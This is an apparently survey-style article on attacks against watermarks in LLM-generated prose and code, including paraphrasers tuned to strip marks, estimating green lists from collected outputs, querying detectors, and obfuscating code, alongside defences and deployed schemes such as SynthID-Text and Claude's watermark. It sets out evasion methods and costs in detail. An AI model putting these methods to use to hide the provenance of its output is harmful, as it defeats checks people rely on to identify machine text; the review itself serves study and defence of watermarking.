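DIPPER, GPT-5.6 Luna and translation programs remove watermarks only as a side effect of rewording a text. Someone who knows how a watermark works can train a paraphraser specifically to remove it.

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key. They call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and they follow it because a company can replace a leaked key much faster than a leaked design. Most watermark designs are public anyway. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) argue in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* that designers had tested their watermarks only against attackers who didn't know the method, which made the attacks weaker than they could have been.

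### A definition of robustness

Diaa and colleagues call a watermark robust if any high-quality paraphrase of a marked text keeps the watermark, except with a small probability ε. For a marked text x and its paraphrase y, they write this as

Pr[the detector misses y and Q(x, y) > δ] < ε

Q measures the quality of the paraphrase, and δ is the lowest acceptable quality (not the bias of a green-list watermark, which has the same symbol). The formula is slightly weaker than the verbal definition. If a paraphraser ruins nine texts in ten and removes the watermark from the tenth, every good paraphrase is free of the watermark, but the formula gives a probability of only 10%. An attacker who can recognise a ruined text will try again.

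In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and others proved that no watermark can resist every attack, assuming the attacker can reliably check a text's quality and make random changes that often preserve it. The attacker keeps making such changes, rejecting any that lower the quality, until the watermark is gone. Diaa and colleagues study a much weaker attacker, who paraphrases each text once, has little computing power, and trains a paraphraser without access to the provider's watermarked text or detector.

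### Learning from successful and failed paraphrases

In outline, the training works as follows:

1. A small open model writes texts that carry the watermark, using keys that the researchers generate themselves.
2. A paraphraser rewrites each text several times.
3. The researchers use their own keys to check which versions kept the watermark, and they also score the quality of each version.
4. They fine-tune the paraphraser to prefer good versions without the watermark over the others.

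The keys vary during training, so the paraphraser has to learn a way of rewriting that works for any key, rather than memorize which tokens are green. The whole process took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10.

Diaa and colleagues tested KGW, Aaronson's scheme and two other sampling-based watermarks, Inverse and Binary. The detector flagged a text when its p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high, was below 0.01. For text from Llama2-13b, the evasion rate was at least 96.6% when the paraphraser had trained on the same watermark and at least 94.3% when it had trained on a different one.

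They compared more attacks on text from the larger Llama3.1-70b, marked with Aaronson's scheme:

| Attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Word-level edits, such as synonyms and contractions | under 20% |
| Llama2-7b, untuned | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 86.1% |
| Llama2-7b, tuned on a different watermark | 90.9% to 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7b, tuned on Aaronson's scheme | 97.3% |

A completely erased watermark would give an evasion rate of 99%, because the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The best attacks come close to this limit but seem to leave some of the watermark in place. At a false positive rate of 10%, an erased watermark would give an evasion rate of 90%, but the actual rate is 80% for KGW and 77% for Aaronson's scheme. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average paraphrase scores about half a standard deviation above the average unmarked text.

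### Longer texts and stronger watermarks

For KGW, paraphrases of about 500 tokens had a median p-value of about 0.10 with the untuned Llama2-7b and 0.4 with the tuned one, compared with an expected 0.5 for unmarked text. These medians correspond to z-scores of about 1.3 and 0.25. Because the z-score grows with the square root of length, a typical paraphrase from the untuned model would reach the 1% threshold at around 1,700 tokens, and one from the tuned model at around 42,000. The second length is very uncertain, because a small change in the p-value alters it greatly. A z-score of 0.5 instead of 0.25 would give about 11,000 tokens, still far longer than an essay.

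One published example is a report on *Don Quixote*. In the watermarked version, 463 of 504 tokens are green, which gives a z-score of 18.8. The untuned paraphrase has 301 green tokens out of 502 and still scores 4.5. The tuned paraphrase has 201 out of 441 and scores −1.9.

A provider could respond by strengthening the watermark. Diaa and colleagues varied KGW's bias while leaving the attack unchanged. The table shows evasion rates. (The published table appears to have its headings for evasion and quality the wrong way round.)

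| Bias | No paraphrasing | Untuned Llama2-7b | Llama2-7b tuned on KGW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 67% | 97% |
| 8 | 0% | 60% | 96% |

Raising the bias from 4 to 8 hardly affected the tuned attack, but it lowered the quality score of the watermarked text from 0.95 to 0.71.

### Why training on one watermark works against others

Diaa and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because all four watermarks work on tokens. A paraphraser trained against any of them learns to avoid repeating the original's token sequences, to find substitutes that don't harm the text, and how much of the text it needs to change. Measurements support this, since the tuned model shared fewer word sequences with the original than the untuned model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o did.

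In these tests, all four watermarks also computed their random choices from the preceding three tokens, so a token kept its score only if the three before it also survived. A paraphraser that breaks up phrases would therefore defeat all of them. This makes the transfer less surprising, and weaker evidence about watermarks with a different structure.

In a smaller test on texts of up to 256 tokens, the tuned 3-billion-parameter paraphrasers offered the best combinations of evasion and quality against Unigram and SynthID-Text. Against KGW and the semantic watermark SIR, GPT-4o was also competitive because it wrote better prose, but it evaded detection less than 90% of the time.

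Watermarks also rely on tokens where the model has a real choice. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced SIRA in *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks*. It exploits this reliance by rewriting the less predictable parts of a text. They report success rates of nearly 100% against seven watermarks without training against any of them. SIRA did much worse in the benchmark by Li and colleagues when the rewritten text also had to be good.

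### What the quality scores miss

Language models also graded the paraphrases. On text from Llama2-13b, the median grade was 0.92 out of 1 for both the untuned paraphraser and the best tuned one. But the main grader, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was given only the question and the paraphrase. The other measures compared the paraphrase with an unwatermarked answer or checked how predictable it was. None of the measures compared it with the watermarked text, so a paraphrase could lose content and still get a high grade.

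The *Don Quixote* example shows such a loss. The original describes Quixote mistaking windmills for giants, a puppet play for a true story and a barber for a duchess. The untuned paraphrase keeps the windmills and the puppet show. The tuned paraphrase reads well but omits all three episodes and the hero's real name, Alonso Quixano. A student might not mind, but someone who needs every fact in a report would have to check the paraphrase against the original.

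Diaa and colleagues acknowledge that grades given by models are noisy and may not match human judgement. They had a weak model rewrite the output of a much stronger one but didn't compare the result with the weak model's own writing, so it isn't clear how much of the stronger model's quality the attacker keeps. They also didn't test any defence designed against their attack.

### Estimating a watermark from its outputs

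An attacker can also collect many watermarked texts and estimate which tokens the watermark favours. A paraphraser can then avoid those tokens. Unlike the tuned paraphraser, this attack targets one provider's key.

Rastogi and Pruthi estimated the lists of the Unigram and SIR watermarks by comparing word frequencies in watermarked and human-written text. About 200,000 watermarked tokens, the equivalent of a thousand short essays, were enough for fairly accurate estimates, which they then used to guide DIPPER. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

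| Watermark | Light paraphrase | Light, guided | Heavy paraphrase | Heavy, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 88.7% | 3.2% | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| SIR | 45.5% | 7.3% | 24.0% | 3.8% |

When Rastogi and Pruthi gave SIR's network text unlike its training data, it favoured similar tokens whatever the context, so SIR behaved almost like a fixed-list watermark. SIR's favoured tokens are supposed to change with the meaning of the text, which should have made the scheme harder to learn. ATW, another semantic scheme, generalised better, and the attack lowered its detection rate by only about 10%.

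The guidance made the paraphrases less faithful to the original meaning. For heavy paraphrases of Unigram text, the median similarity to the original fell from 0.90 to 0.78. This is just above the study's threshold of 0.76 for preserving meaning, so many individual texts must have fallen below it.

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) applied the idea to watermarks whose lists change with the context. They collected 30,000 responses, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. They then paraphrased texts, most of them over 1,000 tokens long. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the text at a false positive rate of 0.1% and the meaning stayed close enough to the original. The ranges cover two source models and two sets of prompts.

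| Watermark | DIPPER alone | DIPPER with estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 1% to 11% | 66% to 94% |
| KGW, h = 1 | 26% to 38% | 77% to 85% |
| KGW with the self-hash rule | 0% to 3% | 76% to 90% |
| KGW, h = 3 | 71% to 92% | 96% to 98% |

The results for the self-hash rule matter most, because researchers had considered it both robust and hard to learn. It is vulnerable because only one nearby token determines each token's colour, so the attacker can pool evidence about pairs of tokens instead of waiting for whole contexts to recur.

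A larger context width makes the rules harder to learn, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove by ordinary paraphrasing, as the last row shows. With h = 3, ordinary paraphrasing alone removed the watermark from most long texts, so the attacker hardly needed the estimates.

Guided paraphrasing can also remove too many green tokens. For KGW with h = 1, the median p-value after the attack was close to 1, which means the texts had far fewer green tokens than human writing. A detector could also treat texts with improbably few green tokens as suspicious, although an attacker could respond by avoiding green tokens less strictly.

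When Li and colleagues took quality into account, general rewriting often did better in their tests than estimating the watermark's rules, so these results don't show that estimating the rules is always better. The strongest estimate-based attack in those tests was B4, which trains a model to imitate the watermarked one. Jovanović and colleagues mostly compared their method with DIPPER, an older paraphraser that leaves much of the wording intact.

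Jovanović and colleagues suggested that sampling-based watermarks might resist estimation, because many leave the model's average output unchanged. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that estimates the key of one such watermark from a few samples. The method is meant for forging the watermark, but anyone who knows the key can also tell which tokens to avoid.

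### Changing the key or using several

Piet and colleagues propose changing the watermark key regularly, so that an attacker would have to collect new samples after every change. But the provider must keep the old keys to check older texts, and anyone who has learned an old key's rules can still remove the watermark from texts written under it.

A provider can also choose among several keys for each response, which mixes the keys' patterns in the samples an attacker collects. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, tested this against forgery based on estimated rules. Forgery succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three and almost never with more than seven. In tests by Jovanović and colleagues, however, it still succeeded about 80% of the time with three keys and 70% with four. They collected up to 24 million tokens, compared with 2.2 million in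 the other study, and attacked the self-hash version of KGW.

Using several watermark keys creates a new weakness. Each key favours different tokens, so averaging the model's choices over many answers to the same request roughly cancels the biases. Pang and colleagues used this to approximate what the model would have written without a watermark. Their removal attack succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with over seven. The detector also has to try every key, so unmarked text is more likely to score high on at least one. With seven keys, keeping the overall false positive rate at 0.1% means raising the threshold from z = 3.1 to about 3.6, so detection takes roughly 40% more text.

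Limiting how much each user can generate helps against both attacks, and Pang and colleagues found that such limits greatly reduced successful forgery. Stealing some watermarks doesn't require the essentially unlimited access to the model that *AGMark* (2026) says such attacks usually assume. For Unigram, 200,000 tokens were enough. An account that sends 30,000 prompts is easier to notice, but an attacker could spread the prompts over many accounts.

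None of these measures stops the tuned paraphraser, because its training already covered many keys and it requires nothing from the provider except the text it will rewrite.

### Limiting access to the detector

An attacker who can query the detector can use its score to choose tokens, without having to estimate anything. Pang and colleagues studied an attacker who could see the detector's exact score and the model's five most likely tokens at each position. The attack removed the watermark from 96% to 100% of texts, depending on the scheme. For KGW, it took an average of 2.4 queries per token, or nearly 500 for a 200-token text.

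Paraphrasing without a detector seems to remove watermarks less reliably. In tests reported in *OpenMarkX* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B rewrote 200-token texts carrying one of two watermarks for open models. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, 25% and 32% of the texts were still detected after one rewrite, and 12% and 17% after three. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Pang and colleagues because the watermarks and models differ.

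Piet and colleagues recommend that providers limit queries, answer only "watermarked" or "not", and look for clusters of similar requests. A limit of 20 queries a day would make the 500-query attack impractical from one account, while a teacher with a few essays would hardly notice it. A yes-or-no answer hides small improvements, so the attacker learns less from each query.

Pang and colleagues also tried adding noise to the detector's score. The noise depends on the text and a secret key, so repeating a query gives the same result and the attacker can't average the noise away. This cut the success rate of forgery from 98% to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy by only one percentage point. It protected less well against removal, because forgery requires finding green tokens, while an attacker who chooses tokens almost at random still weakens the watermark.

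### Reinforcement learning on both sides

Some newer attacks use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many rewrites and receives a reward for good ones. RLCracker uses it to remove watermarks. *RLSpoofer* (2026) uses it to forge them, with only 100 pairs of human-written texts and watermarked paraphrases. It needs no access to the detector or the watermark's rules, and it performed strongly across six watermarks. Forgery adds a pattern rather than destroying one, so this result doesn't measure how easily the same method could remove a watermark, but it shows that an attacker may need far fewer examples than earlier estimation attacks used.

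Designers can train watermarks in a similar way. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of a fixed rule to choose the green and red lists. The reward covers detection, text quality, and resistance to removal and forgery. These goals partly conflict, which makes training unstable, and the system may get a high reward without producing a good watermark.

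*Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) describes a watermark that a language model adds by paraphrasing a finished text. Training the watermark against paraphrasing attacks made it more robust, but paraphrasing still made all the watermarks in the comparison much harder to detect. The paper also points out that a paraphrase could happen to restore the original, unmarked text, in which case no detector could find the watermark.

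Diaa and colleagues suggest training future watermarks against attacks like theirs. But once a provider deployed such a watermark, an attacker who knew the new algorithm could retrain a paraphraser against it for a few dollars. If the watermark depends on a trained network, the provider could keep that network secret along with the key. Outsiders then couldn't use it to generate practice texts, but a paraphraser trained on other watermarks might still work.

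## Rewriting watermarked code

Code is easier to alter safely than prose, and it usually starts with a weaker watermark. A person can check a rewritten program by running its tests, but has to read a paraphrased essay to judge whether its meaning survived. Much of a program, such as its variable names and comments, also has no effect on what it does, and software can change these parts automatically.

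### Few free choices

The grammar of a programming language often leaves only one valid next token. A Python line that begins with "def" must end in a colon, and a variable must keep its earlier name. A watermark's bias at such positions either has no effect or breaks the program. In an example from *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a model should have written "sum" after "return", but the KGW watermark had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the function failed.

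Code samples are also short. Human-written solutions in three common sets of Python problems average 57 tokens. With γ = 0.5, a text of that length needs 44 green tokens (77%) to reach z = 4, while a 200-token text needs 64%.

Even watermarks designed for code can be hard to detect in short functions. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) tested STONE, a green-list scheme that leaves syntax tokens unmarked, on code from a 3-billion-parameter model. After they corrected three errors in STONE's published software, the detector caught 42.8% of the unedited programs at a false positive rate of 1%.

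### Three edits to a five-line function

This Python function returns the largest item in a list:

```
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for item in items:
        best = max(best, item)
    return best
```

If each word, number and symbol counts as one token, and spaces and line breaks don't count, the function has 27 tokens. The effects of an edit depend on the watermark's context width:

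- Renaming "best" to "top" changes four tokens. With h = 1, this disturbs seven of the 27 scores, and with h = 4 it disturbs 15.
- Renaming all three variables changes nine tokens and disturbs 17 scores at h = 1.
- Adding the unused line "spare = 0" before the loop inserts three tokens that are green only by chance. It also gives "for" a new context at h = 1, or the next four tokens new contexts at h = 4.

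The function returns the same result after each of these edits. A code editor can rename a variable everywhere with one command, while replacing a third of the words in prose without changing the meaning would take considerable effort.

Renaming also changes the tokens that carry most of the watermark, which are those where the model had several likely options. When the model first wrote "best", it could have written "top", "result" or "largest_so_far" instead, but after "return" the only likely option was to repeat the name.

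### SWEET and high-entropy tokens

Lee and colleagues designed SWEET to avoid the forced tokens. Before generating each token, the system calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities and applies the green-list bias only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector recalculates the entropy and counts green tokens only at positions above the threshold.

Leaving out the forced tokens removes noise. Suppose a 60-token function has 40 forced tokens, half of them green by chance, and 20 free tokens, of which 18 are green. If the detector counts all 60 tokens, it finds 38 green ones, 8 more than the 30 expected by chance, which gives z = 2.1. If it counts only the free tokens, the excess is still 8, but z rises to 3.6.

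Lee and colleagues compared SWEET with KGW on code generated by StarCoder, an open model for programming. The middle columns show the share of problems solved at settings where the AUC was at least 0.9. The last two columns show the best AUC among settings where the watermark reduced the number of correct solutions by no more than about a tenth.

| Problem set | Solved, unmarked | Solved, KGW | Solved, SWEET | AUC, KGW | AUC, SWEET |
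|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% | 0.63 | 0.82 |

SWEET's detector must run a language model to calculate the entropy, and ideally it should also use the original prompt. Detection was less accurate when generic prompts replaced the original, but still better than with KGW. A smaller model from the same family worked almost as well as the original model.

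SWEET marks tokens that the model could choose freely, so it depends heavily on names. When Lee and colleagues replaced every variable name in 273 programs with a random string, SWEET's AUC fell to about 0.8. Renaming only a few variables weakens detection much less. In Choi and colleagues' tests, eight renamings lowered STONE's detection rate only from 42.8% to 39.5%.

### Repeated edits to short functions

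In *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), Suresh, Ugare and colleagues tested other edits that preserve a program's behaviour. Their software parses a function into a tree of its parts, picks a suitable place at random and makes the edit there. It needs no information about the watermark.

The researchers used Python functions of about 100 tokens generated by LLaMA-7B. The detectors caught fewer than 30% of single functions even before any edits, so the researchers pooled three functions for each test and set the threshold at z = 3. The last two columns show the true positive rate after five edits of the same kind.

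| Edit | Tokens changed by one edit | KGW | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79% | 76% |
| Inserting a print statement | 5% | 58% | 32% |
| Renaming a variable | 12% | 57% | 20% |
| Wrapping a statement in an error handler | 27% | 22% | 11% |
| Inserting an unused statement | 36% | 38% | 1% |
| A random mix of these | 22% on average | 34% | 14% |

Results for CodeLlama-7B were similar. Dilution explains part of the damage. If each unused statement adds 36 tokens to a 100-token function, the original code makes up 100 of 280 tokens after five insertions, which reduces the z-score to 60% of its original value.

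Unigram did worse than KGW throughout, although its fixed green list should withstand edits better. Repeated names are a likely reason. A green name used eight times adds eight green tokens, and one renaming can remove them all. The inserted statements also share a template, and if most of its tokens are red, each insertion lowers the score. With KGW, inserting unused statements raised the false positive rate from zero to 6%, so the template may have been mostly green. The gap may depend partly on which keys were used.

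A detector could undo some of these edits before scoring the code. It could remove many unused statements, because a compiler can recognise them, but it can't recover a variable's original name.

### Obfuscation as a random walk

Obfuscators are programs that make code hard to read without changing its behaviour, and companies use them to hide how their software works. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies overstated the robustness of code watermarks because they tested weaker edits. They analyse watermarks that hash the preceding tokens, including KGW, SWEET and SynthID-Text.

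Their model treats obfuscation as a random walk:

1. Every correct version of a program is a point.
2. A line joins two points if a single edit, such as renaming a variable or swapping one kind of loop for another, turns one version into the other.
3. At each step, the obfuscator picks one of the available edits at random and moves to the new version.
4. Every edit can be undone, and the obfuscator sometimes does nothing.

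After enough steps, the probability that the walk ends at each version depends only on which versions the edits can reach, not on the version where it began. Similarly, the order of a deck of cards after enough shuffles doesn't depend on its starting order. Zhang and colleagues prove the result for the walk from standard results about random walks, assuming the number of reachable versions is finite.

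This doesn't yet defeat the watermark, because the set of reachable versions could contain a trace of it. For example, if the edits never changed the text inside quotation marks, every reachable version would keep the green tokens there. The proof therefore assumes distribution consistency, which means that the detector's results have the same distribution within each set of mutually reachable versions as across all correct programs. Knowing which set a program belongs to then gives no information about the watermark.

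With this assumption, the detector flags an obfuscated program exactly as often as it flags unmarked code. If its false positive rate is ε, it misses a share 1 − ε of the watermarked programs. For a walk that stops early, the share is at least

1 − ε − d

where d measures how far the walk still is from its final distribution. With a false positive rate of 1% and d = 0.01, the detector misses at least 98% of the programs. Under some further conditions, reducing d takes few extra steps, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/d.

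Zhang and colleagues then tested four existing tools, two for Python and two for JavaScript, on code from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. Most tests used a context width of h = 4. Before obfuscation, each of the three watermarks had settings that reached an AUC above 0.9 while keeping more than 80% of the Llama model's correct solutions. Afterwards, all but nine of 1,280 results had an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6. Even a tool that only shortens code brought 97.5% of its results into that range. Narrowing KGW's context to h = 1 didn't help, and the detectors also failed on larger tasks taken from real software projects.

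Every program still passed its tests after being run through three of the tools, while the fourth broke 0.21% of the programs. But obfuscated code is hard to read and maintain, as the study acknowledges, so a student who handed it in would attract attention. It wouldn't attract attention on a website, where visitors rarely look at the code.

### How well the assumption holds

Distribution consistency is not guaranteed. An obfuscator that did nothing would violate it, so the theorem depends on edits that reach enough of the program. To test the assumption, Zhang and colleagues wrote an obfuscator that follows their random-walk model. They ran 30 separate walks of 100 steps from each of 1,620 Python programs, which had an average z-score of 5.9. For each program, they checked whether the 30 resulting z-scores fitted the bell curve expected for unmarked code.

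A statistical test at the 5% level found no significant departure from the curve for 96.1% of the programs. That doesn't prove the assumption for any single program, because with only 30 scores the test would usually miss a faint signal, such as an average score still 0.3 above zero.

The results are stronger evidence when taken together. If a signal of 0.3 had remained in every program, roughly a third of them should have shown significant departures. Only 3.9% did, slightly below the 5% expected by chance. The assumption therefore seems to hold closely for short Python functions and this obfuscator.

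The test doesn't cover JavaScript, and only 53 of the programs carried SynthID-Text. Some of the existing tools always produce the same output for the same program, so the random-walk theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The evidence that detection fails on those tools' output is the AUC near 0.5, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Watermarks in the structure of a program

Other watermarks do not hash tokens. Choi and colleagues mark finished code through its naming style and through pairs of equivalent forms, such as "a < b" and "b > a". Each choice stores part of a 24-bit identifier, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the damage from later edits. Reformatting has no effect because the detector uses the program's parsed structure, not its layout. The detector recovered the identifier from 97.6% of medium-sized files after eight variables were renamed. Swapping the operands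 in every expression like "a + b" reduced recovery to 29.9%.

Rewriting by a language model damaged the watermark far more. The detector recovered the identifier from 32.8% of files after GPT-3.5 refactored them, 1.6% after Qwen3-Coder-30B and none after GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 often left some names or structures unchanged, while the stronger models rewrote nearly everything.

Choi and colleagues also prove that no such watermark can survive a rewriter whose output depends only on what the program does, because marked and unmarked programs with the same behaviour then produce the same distribution of rewrites. Real models don't fully meet this condition, because they see the original code and may copy parts of it. The measured rates also count a recovery only when all 24 bits are right, so a faint trace of the watermark could remain even when recovery fails.

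*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) spreads a four-bit watermark over names, loops, arithmetic and code organisation. A language model applies a suitable change from a private list for each 1 and leaves the code unchanged for each 0. To read the watermark, the owner finds the original program in an archive and has a language model identify which changes were made.

Without an attack, CLASP recovered 98% to nearly 100% of the bits, depending on the programming language. After the researchers renamed every variable, it recovered 82% to 93%, although the renaming also broke more than a tenth of the programs. After GPT-4o rewrote the code, CLASP recovered 77% to 83%, while two older watermarks were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If errors in the four bits are independent, CLASP's whole message survived the GPT-4o rewrite in only 35% to 49% of programs.

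CLASP's robustness comes partly from its archive of original programs, so it has the same limits as retrieval-based detection of prose. An owner who can match a suspicious program to a stored original has evidence of copying even without the watermark.

### Learning to survive a rewrite

*SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write recognisable code. The model is rewarded when its program passes tests and when a second network identifies the program as the model's. The two networks train together, so no one has to specify what the watermark looks like.

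They had two small models refactor the marked code. The table compares AUCs for SWaRL and SWEET.

| Rewriting model | HumanEval, SWEET | HumanEval, SWaRL | MBPP, SWEET | MBPP, SWaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

SWaRL lost less of its signal, but on HumanEval its AUC started lower and ended slightly below SWEET's. Its clearer advantage is code quality. The SWaRL model solved 58% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt, compared with 42% for SWEET and 55% without a watermark. SWaRL's AUC also stayed high on MBPP after Javidnia and colleagues renamed half of the identifiers.

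*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a watermark on rewritten code. One network embeds a four-bit message in finished programs by choosing names and syntax, and another reads the message. A language model rewrites the marked programs and refines its instructions whenever the watermark survives. The two networks then train on the rewrites that removed the watermark.

RoCoMark's AUC was about 0.90 with half of the variables renamed, and averaged 0.742 across rewrites by five language models. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash removed the most of the watermark, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left more of it intact, so results against one rewriting model are a poor guide to results against another. The rewriting instructions also affected detection, with the AUC of an early version of RoCoMark falling to 0.61 when the rewriter was told to change names, loops and control flow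 together.

RoCoMark's lead over older methods was modest. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the model that had supplied training examples, rewrote the code, the detector caught 46% of the marked programs at a false positive rate of 4.6%. The detection rates for two earlier watermarks, RoSeMary and SrcMarker, were 41% and 36%. A four-bit message matches by chance once in 16 tries, so keeping false alarms very rare would require a longer message or several functions from the same source.

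One published example suggests that the training may help by teaching RoCoMark to choose forms that rewriters tend to produce anyway. RoCoMark turned the original function's "for" loop into a "while" loop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then renamed the variables but kept that loop, and the whole message survived. In the versions marked by SrcMarker and RoSeMary, the same model changed the "for" loop into a "while" loop and damaged the message.

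The tests of CLASP, SWaRL and RoCoMark all used attacks chosen by the teams that built them, and none of the three papers reports results against the obfuscators from *Disappearing Ink*. CLASP's attackers didn't know its list of changes, and SWaRL faced only small rewriting models. RoCoMark was trained against changing instructions, but the final comparison used four fixed ones. Results can differ greatly when another team runs the test. SrcMarker kept an AUC of 0.69 in the RoCoMark test with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but Xu and colleagues could recover its bits no better than by guessing after GPT-4o had rewritten the code.

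### Changes with no intent to evade

Programmers make many of the same changes for ordinary reasons. Formatting tools adjust spaces and line breaks, which can alter the tokens that KGW hashes. Code editors rename variables, and refactoring tools restructure functions that are hard to follow. Web developers run JavaScript through minifiers, which shorten names and remove spaces so that pages load faster. Two of the four tools in *Disappearing Ink* were Python minifiers. A missing watermark in published code is therefore no evidence that anyone tried to remove it.

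Some structural watermarks make such changes more likely. In the RoCoMark example, the marking network renamed a list from "arr" to "ENDPOINTS", and Choi and colleagues' scheme may write an ordinary variable in capitals. Python programmers conventionally reserve capitals for constants, so a reviewer unaware of the watermark might well ask for a different name.

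## SynthID-Text and the watermarks now deployed in chatbots

Two companies, Google and Anthropic, now watermark text from their widely used chatbots, and both use SynthID-Text or a version of it. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the text watermark in May 2024, and Google was marking its Gemini chatbot's answers by that October. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from new Claude models.

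### How a tournament leaves a mark

Each candidate token in the SynthID-Text tournament has a g-value of 0 or 1, computed with a key, and the candidate with the higher g-value wins the match. For example, suppose a model has written "The ferry was" and the next word is either "late" or "delayed", each with a probability of 50%. The system draws two candidates from these probabilities, so both may be the same word.

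- If "late" has the value 1 and "delayed" has 0, "late" wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "late", which happens 75% of the time.
- If the values are the other way round, "late" wins 25% of the time.
- If the values are equal, "late" wins 50% of the time.

Over many keys, "late" still wins half of the matches, as it would without a watermark. But the winner's g-value is above one half on average. When the two candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both words have a 0, so its average value is 0.75. When they are the same word, the average is 0.5. If d is the probability that the candidates differ, the winner's average g-value is

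0.5 + 0.25d

This gives 0.625 for the ferry sentence. If only one word fits, d is zero and the match adds no evidence of the watermark. Each round also reduces the variety among the remaining candidates. After a round has raised the probability of "late" to 75%, the next two candidates differ only 37.5% of the time, so later rounds add less evidence.

Sander and colleagues convert the detector's average of these values, the g-score, into a z-score. If S is the sum of N g-values, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability in unmarked text, then

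z = (S − 0.5N) / (0.5√N)

A 200-token text with 30 rounds has 6,000 g-values, so an average of only 0.52 gives z = 3.1. Sander and colleagues use this formula because SynthID's own Bayesian detector, a trained alternative to the plain average, doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate.

### What Google reported about editing

The largest experiment in the *Nature* paper by Dathathri and colleagues measured the quality of watermarked responses. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differed by no more than 0.02%. The main paper gives no detection rates for edited text. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits, including paraphrasing by a language model, weaken such watermarks, but add that paraphrasing "usually does change the text significantly". That defence is weaker now than it was in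 2024. In tests by Luan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna removed nearly all of another watermark while keeping the length and overall meaning close to the original.

Dathathri and colleagues also describe a detector that classifies a text as watermarked or unmarked only when the score is clear, and otherwise labels it uncertain. This keeps the error rate low on the texts it does classify. A lightly paraphrased text might be labeled uncertain instead of unmarked.

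They list several reasons why the mark may be weak before anyone edits the text. Larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, and training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. The tournament may therefore have fewer likely words to choose from in a modern chatbot than in the small models used in most robustness studies.

### Claude's watermark and the European rules

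According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), light editing will probably leave some of Claude's watermark in place, but replacing every word will remove it.

Most real editing falls between those two cases. If Claude's watermark uses a context of four tokens, as in the *Nature* experiments, replacing one token in five at random leaves 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the scores intact. Replacing one in three leaves 13%, and a text would have to be nearly 60 times as long to provide the same evidence as it would unedited. An editor can therefore hide the watermark in an essay long before replacing every word. These figures are only illustrations, because Anthropic hasn't published the context width.

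Anthropic also warns that code and short, factual or merely proofread text carry little of the watermark, because the model has few free choices there. If someone translates their own essay with Claude, the translation is fully marked, because Claude chooses every word.

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which has required providers to mark machine-generated content since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models. The company also signed the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which is meant to help providers meet this requirement and has about 190 signatories. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft also agreed to the rules, which make an exception for very short text, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

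The Act's robustness requirement is vague. Tamim and Khan quote it as requiring marks to be "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust as far as this is technically feasible". It doesn't specify which edits a mark must survive, how long the text must be or a minimum detection rate. A provider could argue that surviving a full paraphrase isn't yet feasible, and most experiments so far would support that.

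The Code also seems to have become more flexible during drafting. The first draft, which Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises, appeared in December 2025 and asked providers for a "multilayered" approach to marking. The second draft, from March 2026, softened several commitments and made some of the proposals optional, according to LexisNexis (2026). Neither summary mentions a detection rate that a text watermark must reach after editing.

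Anthropic's current support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, describes a wider rollout than the August announcement. The watermark now covers models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers use them through other companies' cloud services. The page warns that the detector may miss text after heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing. That warning fits the experimental evidence better than the August remark about replacing every word.

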